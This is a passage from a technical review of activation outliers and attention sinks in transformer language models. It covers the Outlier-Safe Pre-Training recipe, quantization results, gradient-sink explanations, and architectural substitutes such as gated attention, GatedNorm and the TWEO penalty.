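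The balance doesn't explain the later decline. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the size of w kept rising from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation shrank, and McClendon and colleagues don't know why. Their clearest causal result concerns the median activation. The massive activation itself levelled off instead of falling when they used weight decay with a constant learning rate.

They also changed the massive activation during training to see whether it would recover. When they zeroed the weights that write to it, further training rebuilt it. When they doubled those weights during the decline, training pulled the activation back down. Both happened with or without weight decay. A control experiment suggests that training was responding to the whole vector rather than restoring a particular value that the network needs in that channel. Training removed 73% of the excess when they enlarged the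 massive activation alone, and 71% when they instead enlarged the top 16 channels together by enough to lengthen the vector by the same amount.

Weight decay can therefore limit massive activations, but it is poorly suited to eliminating them. If the square-root rule held for the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing its largest activation from 3,818 to 100 would take about 1,460 times the usual weight decay, which is far too much for a model to train well.

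## The Outlier-Safe Pre-Training recipe

After a switch to Muon, at least two parts of a transformer still depend on the channel axes: the per-channel gains in the normalization layers, and the embeddings, which Adam usually still trains. Park and colleagues changed both along with the optimizer and called the combination Outlier-Safe Pre-Training (OSP). They wanted a recipe fit for full-sized training runs, so it had to be nearly as fast as standard training and produce models that existing software can run. Among earlier methods, they considered Shampoo and SOAP too slow, and gated attention and the removal of normalization layers incompatible with that software.

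### How the recipe works

The recipe starts from a LLaMA model in the usual pre-norm layout. It trains the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward blocks with Muon and the embedding layers with Adam.

The recipe keeps Adam for the embeddings partly for speed. Embedding tables have a row for every token in the vocabulary, so Muon's matrix operations take a lot of computation on them and would have slowed training by a further 6%. Jordan and colleagues, who introduced Muon, had also found that models converge better when Adam trains the embeddings. Theory may explain why. *MuonIO* (2026) points out that the stability argument behind Muon concerns layers with dense inputs, whereas the input to an embedding table is in effect a vector with a single 1, which selects one row.

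The normalization layers keep RMSNorm's division but have only one gain, γ, for all channels. Park and colleagues call this single-scale RMSNorm:

$$\text{SSNorm}(h)_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h \rVert}, \qquad \lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{d}\cdot\text{RMS}(h)$$

A shared gain prevents training from amplifying one channel relative to the rest, which separate gains allow. The layer is equivalent to an ordinary RMSNorm with every channel's gain set to γ/√d, so standard software can run it.

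A gain that never changes would be simpler still, but it failed in early experiments. Dividing the normalized vectors by √d, which gives a typical activation of about 0.02 in a model with about 2,000 channels, made activations so small that training began very slowly. Fixing the scale at 1, which presumably gives a typical activation of about 1, made training unstable later on. Park and colleagues infer that a transformer needs to adjust the scale of its activations as it learns, though they publish no loss curves for these attempts. In plots of the finished model, the largest normalized inputs to attention range from about 0.09 in layer 1 to 0.3 in layer 22, so the learned scale ended well below 1, which fits their inference.

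Park and colleagues also cite He and colleagues as evidence that normalization without gains prevents outliers, but in that study the version without gains had the highest kurtosis of the three when trained with AdamW. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) calls the role of gains in training unclear and goes in the opposite direction from OSP, proposing more elaborate gains that differ between branches of the network.

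The last part of the recipe deals with outliers that Adam might create in the embeddings. A learned square matrix P multiplies each token's embedding e before it enters the residual stream, and another, Q, comes just before the output matrix U:

$$h_{\text{first}} = e\,P, \qquad \text{scores} = h_{\text{final}}\,Q\,U$$

Both matrices start out orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The embeddings therefore enter the network at their normal size when training begins. The matrices can change freely during training. Afterward, one can multiply P into the embedding table and Q into U once and store the results. The merged model has the same shape as an ordinary LLaMA and computes the same outputs as it did before the merge.

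These projections change how training proceeds but give the network no new abilities, since the embedding table could have learned its product with P directly. If Adam makes one channel of the embeddings large, P can spread that value over many channels without shortening the vector, which may or may not count as removing an outlier. The two matrices, each about 2,000 by 2,000, add only about 8 million parameters to a model of 1.4 billion, and only until the merge.

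### Speed and memory

Park and colleagues compared the cost of the optimizers on a cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips. Their memory figures are theoretical counts, shown here relative to Adam:

| Optimizer | Tokens per second | Memory | Compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4.07 million | 100% | 2.5 minutes |
| Muon | 3.99 million | 67% | 3.8 minutes |
| Shampoo | 3.07 million | 313% | 24.4 minutes |
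| SOAP | – | 280% | at least 3 hours |

Muon needs a third less memory than Adam for weights and optimizer data because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. It does not reduce the memory that activations take up during training. Shampoo and SOAP also store large square matrices for every weight matrix. At these speeds, training on a trillion tokens would take about 68 hours with Adam, 70 with Muon and 90 with Shampoo.

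### What each part contributes

To separate the effects, Park and colleagues trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, synthetic textbooks and Python code. Each step used 4 million tokens in sequences of 2,048, and weight decay was 0.01. The learning rate rose over the first 5 billion tokens to a peak of 0.005 for Adam and 0.0005 for Muon, stayed constant, and then fell to zero over the last 20% of training.

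The table gives excess kurtosis, perplexity on Wikipedia text and the average score on ten benchmarks. The last two columns give perplexity after rounding weights, activations and the stored keys and values of earlier tokens to 4 bits. For the last column, the model also applies a Hadamard transform, a fixed rotation that spreads large values, inside its feed-forward blocks.

| Recipe | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Benchmark average | 4-bit perplexity | 4-bit, with rotation |
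|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Muon, including embeddings | 361.35 | 11.7 | 41.0 | 800,000 | 24.8 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 10,000 | 15.8 |
| Muon, single gain | 66.69 | 11.2 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 34.1 |
| Muon, embedding projections | 703.23 | 12.3 | 40.0 | 114.6 | 22.3 |
| Muon, single gain and projections (OSP) | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 | 19.6 | 13.5 |

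Muon alone lowers kurtosis by only 13%. Adding just the single gain to Muon cuts it by a further factor of about 24, and adding just the projections cuts it by a factor of about 2. If these two effects multiplied, the full recipe would have a kurtosis of about 30. It is actually 0.04, practically that of a normal distribution. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers spread through the whole network once they form anywhere, so a recipe has to eliminate every source. In line with this, only the full recipe kept kurtosis near zero throughout training.

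Before quantization, the full recipe performs about as well as Adam, with slightly better perplexity and a benchmark average 0.1 points lower. Only the projections visibly hurt performance. When the model keeps separate gains, they raise perplexity from 11.4 to 12.3 and lower the average by 1.5 points. With a single gain, they don't raise perplexity but still lower the average by 0.4 points. The table has no ranges from repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths may be chance.

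Quantization damage doesn't closely follow kurtosis. With rotation in the feed-forward blocks, the model trained with Muon alone reaches a perplexity of 15.8 at 4 bits. That is better than the version with a single gain, even though that version's kurtosis is more than twenty times lower. The Muon-only model also averages 38.4 on the benchmarks, close to OSP's 38.9. Since this rotation acts only on values inside the feed-forward blocks, those values must cause most of the damage in the Muon-only model. The Adam model still performs badly with the same rotation, so it must have serious problems elsewhere too.

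The benefit also depends on the number of bits. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, the benchmark average is 39.7 for Adam and 40.6 for OSP. The Adam model's performance collapses only when its activations are also quantized to 4 bits.

### What the missing Adam runs leave open

The table covers five of the eight ways to combine the two optimizers with the single gain and the projections, not counting the extra version that also uses Muon for embeddings. The three missing combinations use Adam with the single gain, the projections, or both. The ablation therefore shows that Muon needs the architectural changes to prevent outliers. It doesn't show whether those changes need Muon, because Adam with both changes might have reached the same kurtosis.

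Older experiments suggest that OSP would not have prevented outliers without Muon. In Kaul's models, a single gain and an altered softmax did not prevent outliers until OrthoAdam replaced Adam. The shared-rotation model of Elhage and colleagues is an even closer comparison, since it also used Adam and a single gain. Its rotation is roughly equivalent to adding a fixed projection after the embeddings and its inverse before the output, but the outliers remained and the rotation only kept the measure from detecting them. Muon is therefore probably an essential part of OSP, although the shared-rotation model had only 200 million parameters and its rotation was not trainable.

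One can't estimate the missing results by adding up the separate effects, because optimizers and normalization layers interact. *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (2026) shows this for loss. Replacing RMSNorm with Derf, the channel-by-channel function described earlier, raised the loss by 0.97 with Muon. The reported interaction of 0.659 implies a rise of about 0.31 with AdamW. Muon made the weights grow faster, which pushed 83% of Derf's inputs into the range where the function flattens, compared with 10% with AdamW. Lowering one setting of Derf from 0.5 to 0.3 removed about 80% of the increase with Muon but made AdamW slightly worse, which reversed the sign of the interaction.

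An Adam baseline with a lower learning rate and more weight decay might have had a kurtosis well below 1,819. The baseline's peak learning rate of 0.005 is five times the 0.001 used in many of the experiments by He and colleagues, who found that lowering the rate reduced kurtosis. Adam's rate isn't directly comparable with Muon's, because the two optimizers scale their steps differently. The baseline's weight decay of 0.01 is a tenth of the standard setting in the 7-billion-parameter experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, where turning decay off more than tripled the largest activation.

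An AdamW model can survive 4-bit rounding. In the study by Vlassis and colleagues, the largest AdamW model stayed far above chance, while the Muon model collapsed. Park and colleagues found the reverse. Apart from learning-rate tuning, the most likely reasons for the difference are architectural. The models of Vlassis and colleagues had QK-normalization and a squared ReLU in their feed-forward blocks, while LLaMA has neither and uses SwiGLU, which promotes outliers. OSP's advantage over Adam may therefore be smaller in other architectures.

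Park and colleagues acknowledge another gap: they did not extensively compare Muon with other non-diagonal optimizers, such as Shampoo and SOAP, because compiling the training program took too long. Their group has nevertheless released dmis-lab's *OSP-1.4B-100B-Shampoo-SSNorm*, whose name indicates that it was trained with Shampoo and a single gain on 100 billion tokens. The paper's ablation does not include this model, but anyone can download it and measure its outliers.

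### Training on one trillion tokens

Park and colleagues then trained the Adam and OSP models again on a trillion tokens. Longer training could be a harder test because outliers may keep growing, though the evidence for this is mixed. *S2D* (2026) compares three image encoders trained with AdamW and finds larger outliers in the ones with more extensive pretraining, but doubling the training data halved the largest activation in the language model of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Excess kurtosis stayed low in the OSP model for the whole run.

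After simple rounding to 4 bits, the OSP model averaged 35.7 on the ten benchmarks and the Adam model 26.5. Some individual scores make the difference clearer:

| Benchmark | Adam, unquantized | OSP, unquantized | Adam, 4 bits | OSP, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 59.5 | 57.5 | 25.7 | 45.9 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 64.0 | 61.3 | 26.8 | 44.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.1 | 75.5 | 49.0 | 65.6 |
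| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 23.9 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Average of all ten | 45.9 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 35.7 |

At 4 bits, the Adam model does no better than guessing. The OSP model keeps a good part of its ability on multiple-choice questions but loses nearly all of it in mathematics. Twelve open models of similar size, including versions of Qwen and LLaMA, averaged between 26.2 and 29.3 when quantized the same way. Their results show that the collapse is common, but they can't isolate its cause because these models differ from OSP in data and architecture as well as optimizer.

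Without quantization, the Adam model outscores the OSP model on nine of the ten benchmarks. Its lead in average score grew from 0.1 points at 100 billion tokens to 1.5 points at a trillion. Park and colleagues call OSP's performance comparable to that of open models trained with Adam, which is a looser standard than matching their own Adam model.

The longer run also made OSP harder to quantize. Between 100 billion and a trillion tokens, its unquantized average rose from 41.4 to 44.4, but its 4-bit average fell from 37.5 to 35.7. Kurtosis did not predict this, much as in Armstrong's study of Pythia-160m.

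Activation plots of the trillion-token models suggest one possible cause. In layer 22, the scale for the input to the second matrix of the feed-forward block runs up to 5,000 in the OSP model and 80 in the Adam model. With 16 evenly spaced levels, a range of 5,000 puts neighbouring levels about 333 apart, so nearly every ordinary value of the affected token would round to zero. Such an extreme value would also push excess kurtosis far above zero, so the reported kurtosis presumably does not cover this tensor.

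OSP therefore seems to have kept outliers out of the residual stream, at least the kind that kurtosis detects, but not out of the whole network. This matters for theories of how outliers arise as well as for quantization. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes large inputs to this same matrix in early layers as the first step toward massive activations and attention sinks. In the OSP plots, the extreme value appears much deeper in the network, and the inputs to the matrix in layers 1, 7 and 15 stay below about 40.

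### Better quantization methods narrow the gap

Simple rounding is a severe test that engineers can usually avoid. Park and colleagues also applied more careful methods to their Adam and OSP models and measured perplexity at 4 bits:

| Method | Adam | OSP |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 14,475.51 | 45.92 |
| Rotation in feed-forward blocks | 4,794.00 | 19.27 |
| GPTQ | 3,723.46 | 14.29 |
| QuaRot | 16.62 | 14.38 |
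| SpinQuant | 14.94 | 13.66 |

GPTQ chooses how to round each weight so that the errors partly cancel out. QuaRot rotates weights and activations throughout the network, and SpinQuant learns which rotations to use. With SpinQuant, the Adam model's perplexity is only 9% higher than OSP's, so rotation after training can fix most of the Adam model's problem.

In practice, OSP needs less of this work. With GPTQ it reaches a perplexity of 14.29, better than the Adam model's best result with learned rotations. It also stays ahead of the Adam model with every method. But the table has no unquantized perplexities, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap comes from quantization.

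### Attention sinks without massive activations

Park and colleagues used the trained models to test whether attention sinks cause outliers. They searched for activations more than six standard deviations from the mean. They found massive activations at delimiters and similar tokens in the Adam model but report none in any component of the OSP model that they examined. (The plot of layer 22 is hard to reconcile with this unless they left that tensor out.) The OSP model still had many heads that put much of their attention on the first tokens, though they do not report what share.

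In these heads, the Adam model's queries and keys had very large values in a few channels, while those of the OSP model had their magnitude spread over many channels. Most tokens in the Adam model also had negative attention scores. The OSP model's scores were more evenly balanced around zero.

Bondarenko and colleagues had proposed in 2023 that outliers arise when a head tries to do nothing. To leave a token's vector almost unchanged, the head puts its attention on an unimportant token and needs nearly zero weight everywhere else. This drives the other scores towards minus infinity, which takes extreme activations. Park and colleagues reply that the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose a head must give 90% of its attention to one token among 1,000. The score of that token must exceed the others by about 9.1, since

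$$\frac{e^{9.1}}{e^{9.1} + 999} \approx 0.9$$

Scores of 0 for the sink and −9.1 for the other tokens achieve this, but so do 4.55 and −4.55. A head therefore does not need extreme negative scores to do nothing. On this view, sinks do not inherently cause massive activations; models that already tend to concentrate values in a few channels use those channels to build their sinks.

Park and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. Rotating a query and a key together spreads their values over more channels without changing their dot product, so the spreading alone can't explain why the scores became more balanced. The comparison is also between two finished models that differ in optimizer, gains and projections. It shows that sinks can exist without the usual massive activations, but not why the model trained with Adam formed them differently.

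Results from other models support the basic finding. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also found a strong attention sink without large activation outliers. It measured the length of each token's vector, which was much smaller than in the baseline. This measure is useful because rotation cannot affect it, whereas rotation can affect a search for extreme values in single channels. The finding also agrees with the DyT results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

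### Replications and larger runs

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the full recipe or a run larger than the original 1.4 billion parameters. Park and colleagues had planned to test models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Muon itself is used much more widely. *MuonIO* lists Moonlight and Kimi K2 among the large models trained with Muon. These models show that Muon works at scale, but they are weak evidence for OSP, since Muon without the other changes barely lowered kurtosis in the ablation.

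Larger tests are all the more necessary because Park and colleagues make the general claim that outliers are "not inherent to LLMs" but result from the training strategy. Qiu and colleagues studied models with up to 24 billion parameters and up to a trillion training tokens, and found that removing outliers without a substitute harms performance. The two results need not conflict, because OSP still normalizes over the whole vector, so a large component spread across many channels could shrink the other components. Measuring token norms and singular values in the released OSP models would show, without new training, whether they contain such a component.

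## Suppressing outliers directly and replacing the job they do

Replacing outliers requires knowing what they do for a network, and researchers have proposed several competing explanations. They have tested these explanations by blocking large values during training to see whether the model gets worse, and by building the supposed function into the architecture to see whether the outliers disappear.

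### Letting an attention head do nothing

In Bondarenko and colleagues' account, a head does nothing by putting most of its attention on an unimportant token s, whose value vector is very small. The head's output for token i is

$$o_i = a_{is}\, v_s + \sum_{j \neq s} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

If v_s is zero and a_is is 0.95, the output is one-twentieth as large as it would be without token s.

The first term is the fixed bias that Sun and colleagues identified, since v_s is nearly the same in every text. The massive activations that produce it barely vary. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest averages −1,277.5 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 14.6. Sun and colleagues suggest that networks store this constant at the first token because every later token can attend to it, and at delimiters because these have little meaning to overwrite.

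### How massive activations produce a constant vector

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how LLaMA and Qwen models build this constant. LLaMA2-7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Block 4 creates the massive activations, and block 62 cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

Block 4 is a feed-forward block of the SwiGLU type, which multiplies two linear projections of its input after passing one of them through a smooth function. For the tokens that develop massive activations, this function changes almost nothing, so the block's output in channel k is roughly the square of a single projection:

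$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

Here x is the normalized input, s is a unit vector, and λ_k is a multiplier that is very large in only a few channels. These channels have nearly the same direction s, so they become large together and in almost fixed proportions.

The first token reliably points in this direction because it can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in early layers, with a similar result.

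The large values then persist in the residual stream because later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels. The values in these channels keep fixed ratios to one another, so a first token and a full stop have almost identical vectors after RMSNorm. Their keys usually lie in only one or two dimensions of a head's key space, and heads whose queries point in the same direction develop an attention sink.

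SwiGLU makes this process efficient but isn't essential. The 7-billion-parameter model had a largest activation of 3,369 with GELU feed-forward blocks, compared with 3,818 with SwiGLU. The largest activation was only 688 with single linear layers and 637 with only attention blocks, because those networks had to build the value up over many layers.

The size of massive activations also can't depend only on sink formation. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 13.0%. The largest activation rose to 38,470, and perplexity stayed at 10.1.

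*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) makes the stronger claim that massive activations, rather than the softmax, cause attention sinks. The models described earlier that form sinks without massive activations are evidence against this as a general rule. The paper also reports that completely removing sinks worsened performance, while moderately weakening them improved it.

### Damping gradients at the first token

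Because of normalization, making a token's whole vector ten times longer hardly changes what the next block computes. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the length mainly affects gradients during training.

Let δ_t be the gradient that arrives at a head's output for token t. The gradient for the value vector of token s is then

$$\nabla_{v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\,\delta_t$$

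The attention weights thus determine how much of each later token's gradient reaches token s. If 2,000 tokens each give half their attention to the first token, its weights in this sum add up to 1,000, compared with an average of 1 across all tokens. Gradients from different tokens partly cancel, so the actual concentration is smaller. In models with 0.1 to 9 billion parameters, the first token's gradient at the attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

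The damping described earlier, which grows with the length of a token's vector, can offset this. For an input x and output y, RMSNorm limits the gradient it passes back:

$$\lVert \nabla_x \rVert \le \frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\text{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert \nabla_y \rVert$$

On this account, massive activations grow because they protect earlier layers from the gradient that collects at the sink.

If so, another way of weakening that gradient should make massive activations smaller without removing the sinks. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which rescales each value vector:

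$$\hat{v} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

C is a positive number learned for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. When ‖v‖² is C/9, V-scale multiplies the gradient component perpendicular to v by 0.10 and the component along v by 0.28. When ‖v‖² is 9C, the factors are 0.90 and 1.08.

In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio at the first token from 40.3 to 5.6. The first token's vector became much shorter, while attention sinks remained strong. But V-scale also shrinks the values themselves, which could explain the shorter vector. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control that altered only the values' gradients. This control also suppressed massive activations and kept substantial sinks.

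The control is the best evidence for the gradient account because the network computes its output like an ordinary transformer and has no explicit forward substitute for the massive activations, such as a gate or an extra key. With full V-scale, a 1-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 22.83 after 26 billion training tokens, compared with 22.84 for the baseline. Accuracy at finding one of several facts in a 2,048-token text rose from 65.0% to 71.6%, though some other scores fell slightly.

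The account has limits. Chen and colleagues ran the control only at 0.3 billion parameters, and their results concern massive activations at the first token, not outlier channels. The inequality sets only a minimum size for a given amount of damping, and, as McClendon and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict that massive activations will peak and then decline. If sinks create the pressure, weaker sinks should go with smaller massive activations, but the run trained only on late positions showed the opposite. That run may not be a fair test, because small amounts of attention from thousands of tokens can still add up to a large gradient.

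### Shrinking the other channels

According to Qiu and colleagues, the job of outliers is outlier-driven rescaling. The RMSNorm in this example has four channels, with gains of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01:

| Input | Root mean square | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1, 2, 2) | 2.1 | (1.41, −0.47, 0.94, 0.01) |
| (3, −1, 2, 20) | 10.2 | (0.29, −0.10, 0.20, 0.02) |
| (3, −1, 2, 40) | 20.1 | (0.15, −0.05, 0.10, 0.02) |

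Raising the last channel from 20 to 40 halves the other three outputs and keeps their proportions. The outlier itself hardly reaches the next block, because its gain is so small. In general, if the outlier makes up a fraction r of the vector's length, and its gain is at most ε times the largest gain, then

$$\text{RMS}(\text{output}) \le \max_i |g_i|\,\sqrt{(1-r^2) + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

This limit falls as the outlier grows.

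Trained networks do have such small gains. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, channel 304 was large at nearly every token, and its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed near 1. Qiu and colleagues see a parallel with attention sinks, where the sink token gets a large weight but has a small value vector. In both cases, normalization with one large number makes the others smaller, and the large number then contributes little itself.

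It is less obvious why an outlier that is constant across tokens would help, since smaller gains could shrink the other channels just as well. A constant outlier may help by preserving differences in size between tokens. RMSNorm gives (3, −1, 2) and (6, −2, 4) the same output, but if both tokens also have a 40 in a fourth channel, the second token's first three outputs are almost twice as large as the first token's. The experiments do not isolate this effect, and Qiu and colleagues leave open why training benefits from rescaling.

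### Suppression without a substitute

Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis in the same series of 2-billion-parameter models as Dynamic Tanh. They clipped the residual stream, replacing any value beyond a threshold with the threshold. They also replaced SwiGLU's smooth function, which has no upper limit, with a sigmoid, which always lies between 0 and 1. The table includes the same changes in models with gated attention:

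| Model | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipping at 10 or 100 | – | diverged |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks | 800 | 1.955 |

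Without gates, clipping at 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006, and the sigmoid raised it by 0.011. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 no longer made training diverge, and it raised the final loss by only 0.003.

The divergence at 100 is weaker evidence than it seems, because clipping does more than keep values small. It overwrites large values during the computation and normally blocks the gradient through them. Qiu and colleagues also report these runs at only one peak learning rate, 0.0043, which is high. They tried lower rates for Dynamic Tanh, but the table has no clipped model at a lower rate.

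The sigmoid results are more informative because the sigmoid is worse than SwiGLU by 0.011 without gated attention but better by 0.002 with it. This fits the idea that SwiGLU's advantage comes partly from its ability to produce outliers. However, the table gives no ranges from repeated runs, and a difference of 0.002 could easily be due to chance.

The model with gated attention and clipping at 10 also had a slightly lower loss than the standard model, 1.960 against 1.964. A transformer of this size can therefore reach the standard loss with no residual-stream value above 10, if it has gated attention.

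### Substitutes inside attention

Several designs let a head turn its output down without a sink token. One is the extra key k′ and value v′ that Sun and colleagues added to each head. The learned term in GPT-OSS is simpler, a number b in the softmax's denominator:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} = \frac{Z_i}{Z_i + e^{b}} \cdot \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$$

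The right-hand side is the ordinary softmax weight multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. If b is 3 and Z is 1, this factor shrinks the head's output to about 5% of what ordinary softmax would give. Setting b to 0 gives softmax-1, which Kaul used. With an extra key k′ and value v′, the score between the query and k′ replaces b, and the head adds the remaining weight times v′ to its output.

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed two other designs in 2023. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

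$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,a_{ij} + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, every weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head can then ignore a token without an extremely negative score. Gated attention leaves the softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a learned gate that depends on the token's input vector x:

$$o_i' = \sigma(W x_i) \odot o_i$$

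Here σ is the sigmoid and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel. The gate can also be a single number per head.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues used gates to find out what kind of control a head needs. They trained 7-billion-parameter models whose gates depended on different information:

| What the gate depends on | Gate for each | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
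| No gate | – | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| The token's current vector | channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| The token's current vector | head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| The token's current vector | token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (a learned constant) | token | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
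| The token's position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| The token's embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Only gates computed from the current vector removed most of the massive activations. A constant gate roughly halved the largest activation but left most of the sinks, which nearly vanished only when each head or channel had its own gate. Sinks therefore seem to let a network turn down individual heads depending on the context.

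This can be reconciled with the constant-bias account. Even when the sink's key and value are constant, each token's query determines how much attention the sink receives, so a constant sink can produce a variable gate. This may also explain why a constant key and value can replace massive activations but a constant gate can't.

Sinks nearly disappear with no increase in perplexity, which also seems to contradict the claim in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that removing them completely is harmful. A likely explanation is that the gate takes over the sinks' function.

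These substitutes sometimes suppress outliers less completely than the table shows. In *TWEO*, Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared several of them with their own method. In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a learned key and value lowered the highest activation seen during training from 823 to 163. In Swin-T, an image model, a gate lowered it only from 1,556 to 976, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.7%. In the 2-billion-parameter models of Qiu and colleagues, the largest activation was still 2,800 with gated attention. One reason for the difference may be their learning rate, which was about 14 times that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Another is that gated attention leaves outlier channels largely in place.

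### PreAffine and GatedNorm

Qiu and colleagues therefore developed two changes to the normalization layers, which they added to models that already had gated attention. PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned number before normalization:

$$\text{PreAffine}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$$

PreAffine moves the outlier into the normalization layer by multiplying each channel by a factor λ before normalizing. If λ is 7 in one channel, a value of 10 enters the normalization as 70, so the network can keep a moderate value in the residual stream and still get the shrinking effect of a large one. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, λ rose to 7.19 in one channel, where the gain after normalization was only 0.06.

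GatedNorm provides another way to rescale. It applies a gate to the normalized vector y:

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\text{swish}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y$$

W_down reduces y to 16 numbers, W_up expands them to one gate per channel, and swish is the smooth function used in SwiGLU. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the matrices increase the parameter count by about 0.2%, and the model runs about 5% slower.

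| Model (all with gated attention) | Largest activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| PreAffine, sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks | 150 | 1.952 |
| GatedNorm, sigmoid in the feed-forward blocks | 280 | 1.948 |

The gains are further evidence that GatedNorm does what the outliers did. In the large model with GatedNorm, the gain furthest from 1 was 0.73, so the network no longer had to suppress a particular channel after normalization.

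The improvement in loss is weaker evidence, because it probably comes from GatedNorm controlling channels separately, which an outlier cannot do. An outlier in RMSNorm shrinks all other channels by the same factor, so the closest substitute is a single gate for the whole vector. Qiu and colleagues tried this and found that it reduced outlier channels about as much as GatedNorm did but left the loss close to the baseline's.

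The largest tests used mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their feed-forward parameters for each token. They also combined softmax attention with linear attention, which has no softmax. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Model | Gated attention | With PreAffine | With GatedNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 41.7 | 42.9 | 43.1 |
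| 24.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 52.7 | 53.0 | 54.8 |
| 24.6 billion parameters, weights and activations in 4 bits | 50.9 | 49.8 | 53.4 |

GatedNorm had the best average in every row. In the larger model it led by 2.1 points, 0.8 of which came from a single mathematics benchmark, where the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7. All of these models had gated attention, so the comparison shows the effect of reducing outlier channels but not of removing massive activations.

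PreAffine cut the larger model's peak activation from 1,960 to 988 but made quantization more damaging. At 4 bits, the model's average score fell by 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 for gated attention alone and 1.4 with GatedNorm. Moving large values from the residual stream into the normalization layer evidently does not solve the problem they cause in low-precision arithmetic.

With PreAffine, activations surged in the first 10% of training and then fell as λ grew, while with GatedNorm they stayed low throughout. This difference matters for low-precision training.

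The substitutes leave different phenomena behind:

| Change | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Outlier channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sink (GPT-OSS) | none on real tokens | none | remain |
| Gated attention (Qwen3-Next) | weak | none prominent | remain |
| Linear attention | no softmax | none | remain |
| V-scale | remain | much smaller | not reported |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | weak | reduced | mostly moved into normalization |
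| Gated attention and GatedNorm | weak | reduced | mostly gone |

None of the changes made only to attention removed the outlier channels. Massive activations and outlier channels therefore seem to have at least partly separate causes, even if both act through normalization.

### Penalties without an explicit substitute

TWEO, short for Transformers Without Extreme Outliers, leaves the architecture as it is and adds a penalty to the training loss. For a model with L layers, the penalty is

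$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TWEO}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{|A_\ell|}{\tau}\right)^4\right]$$

A_ℓ contains the residual-stream values after layer ℓ, and τ is normally 3. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The total loss includes this penalty multiplied by 0.01.

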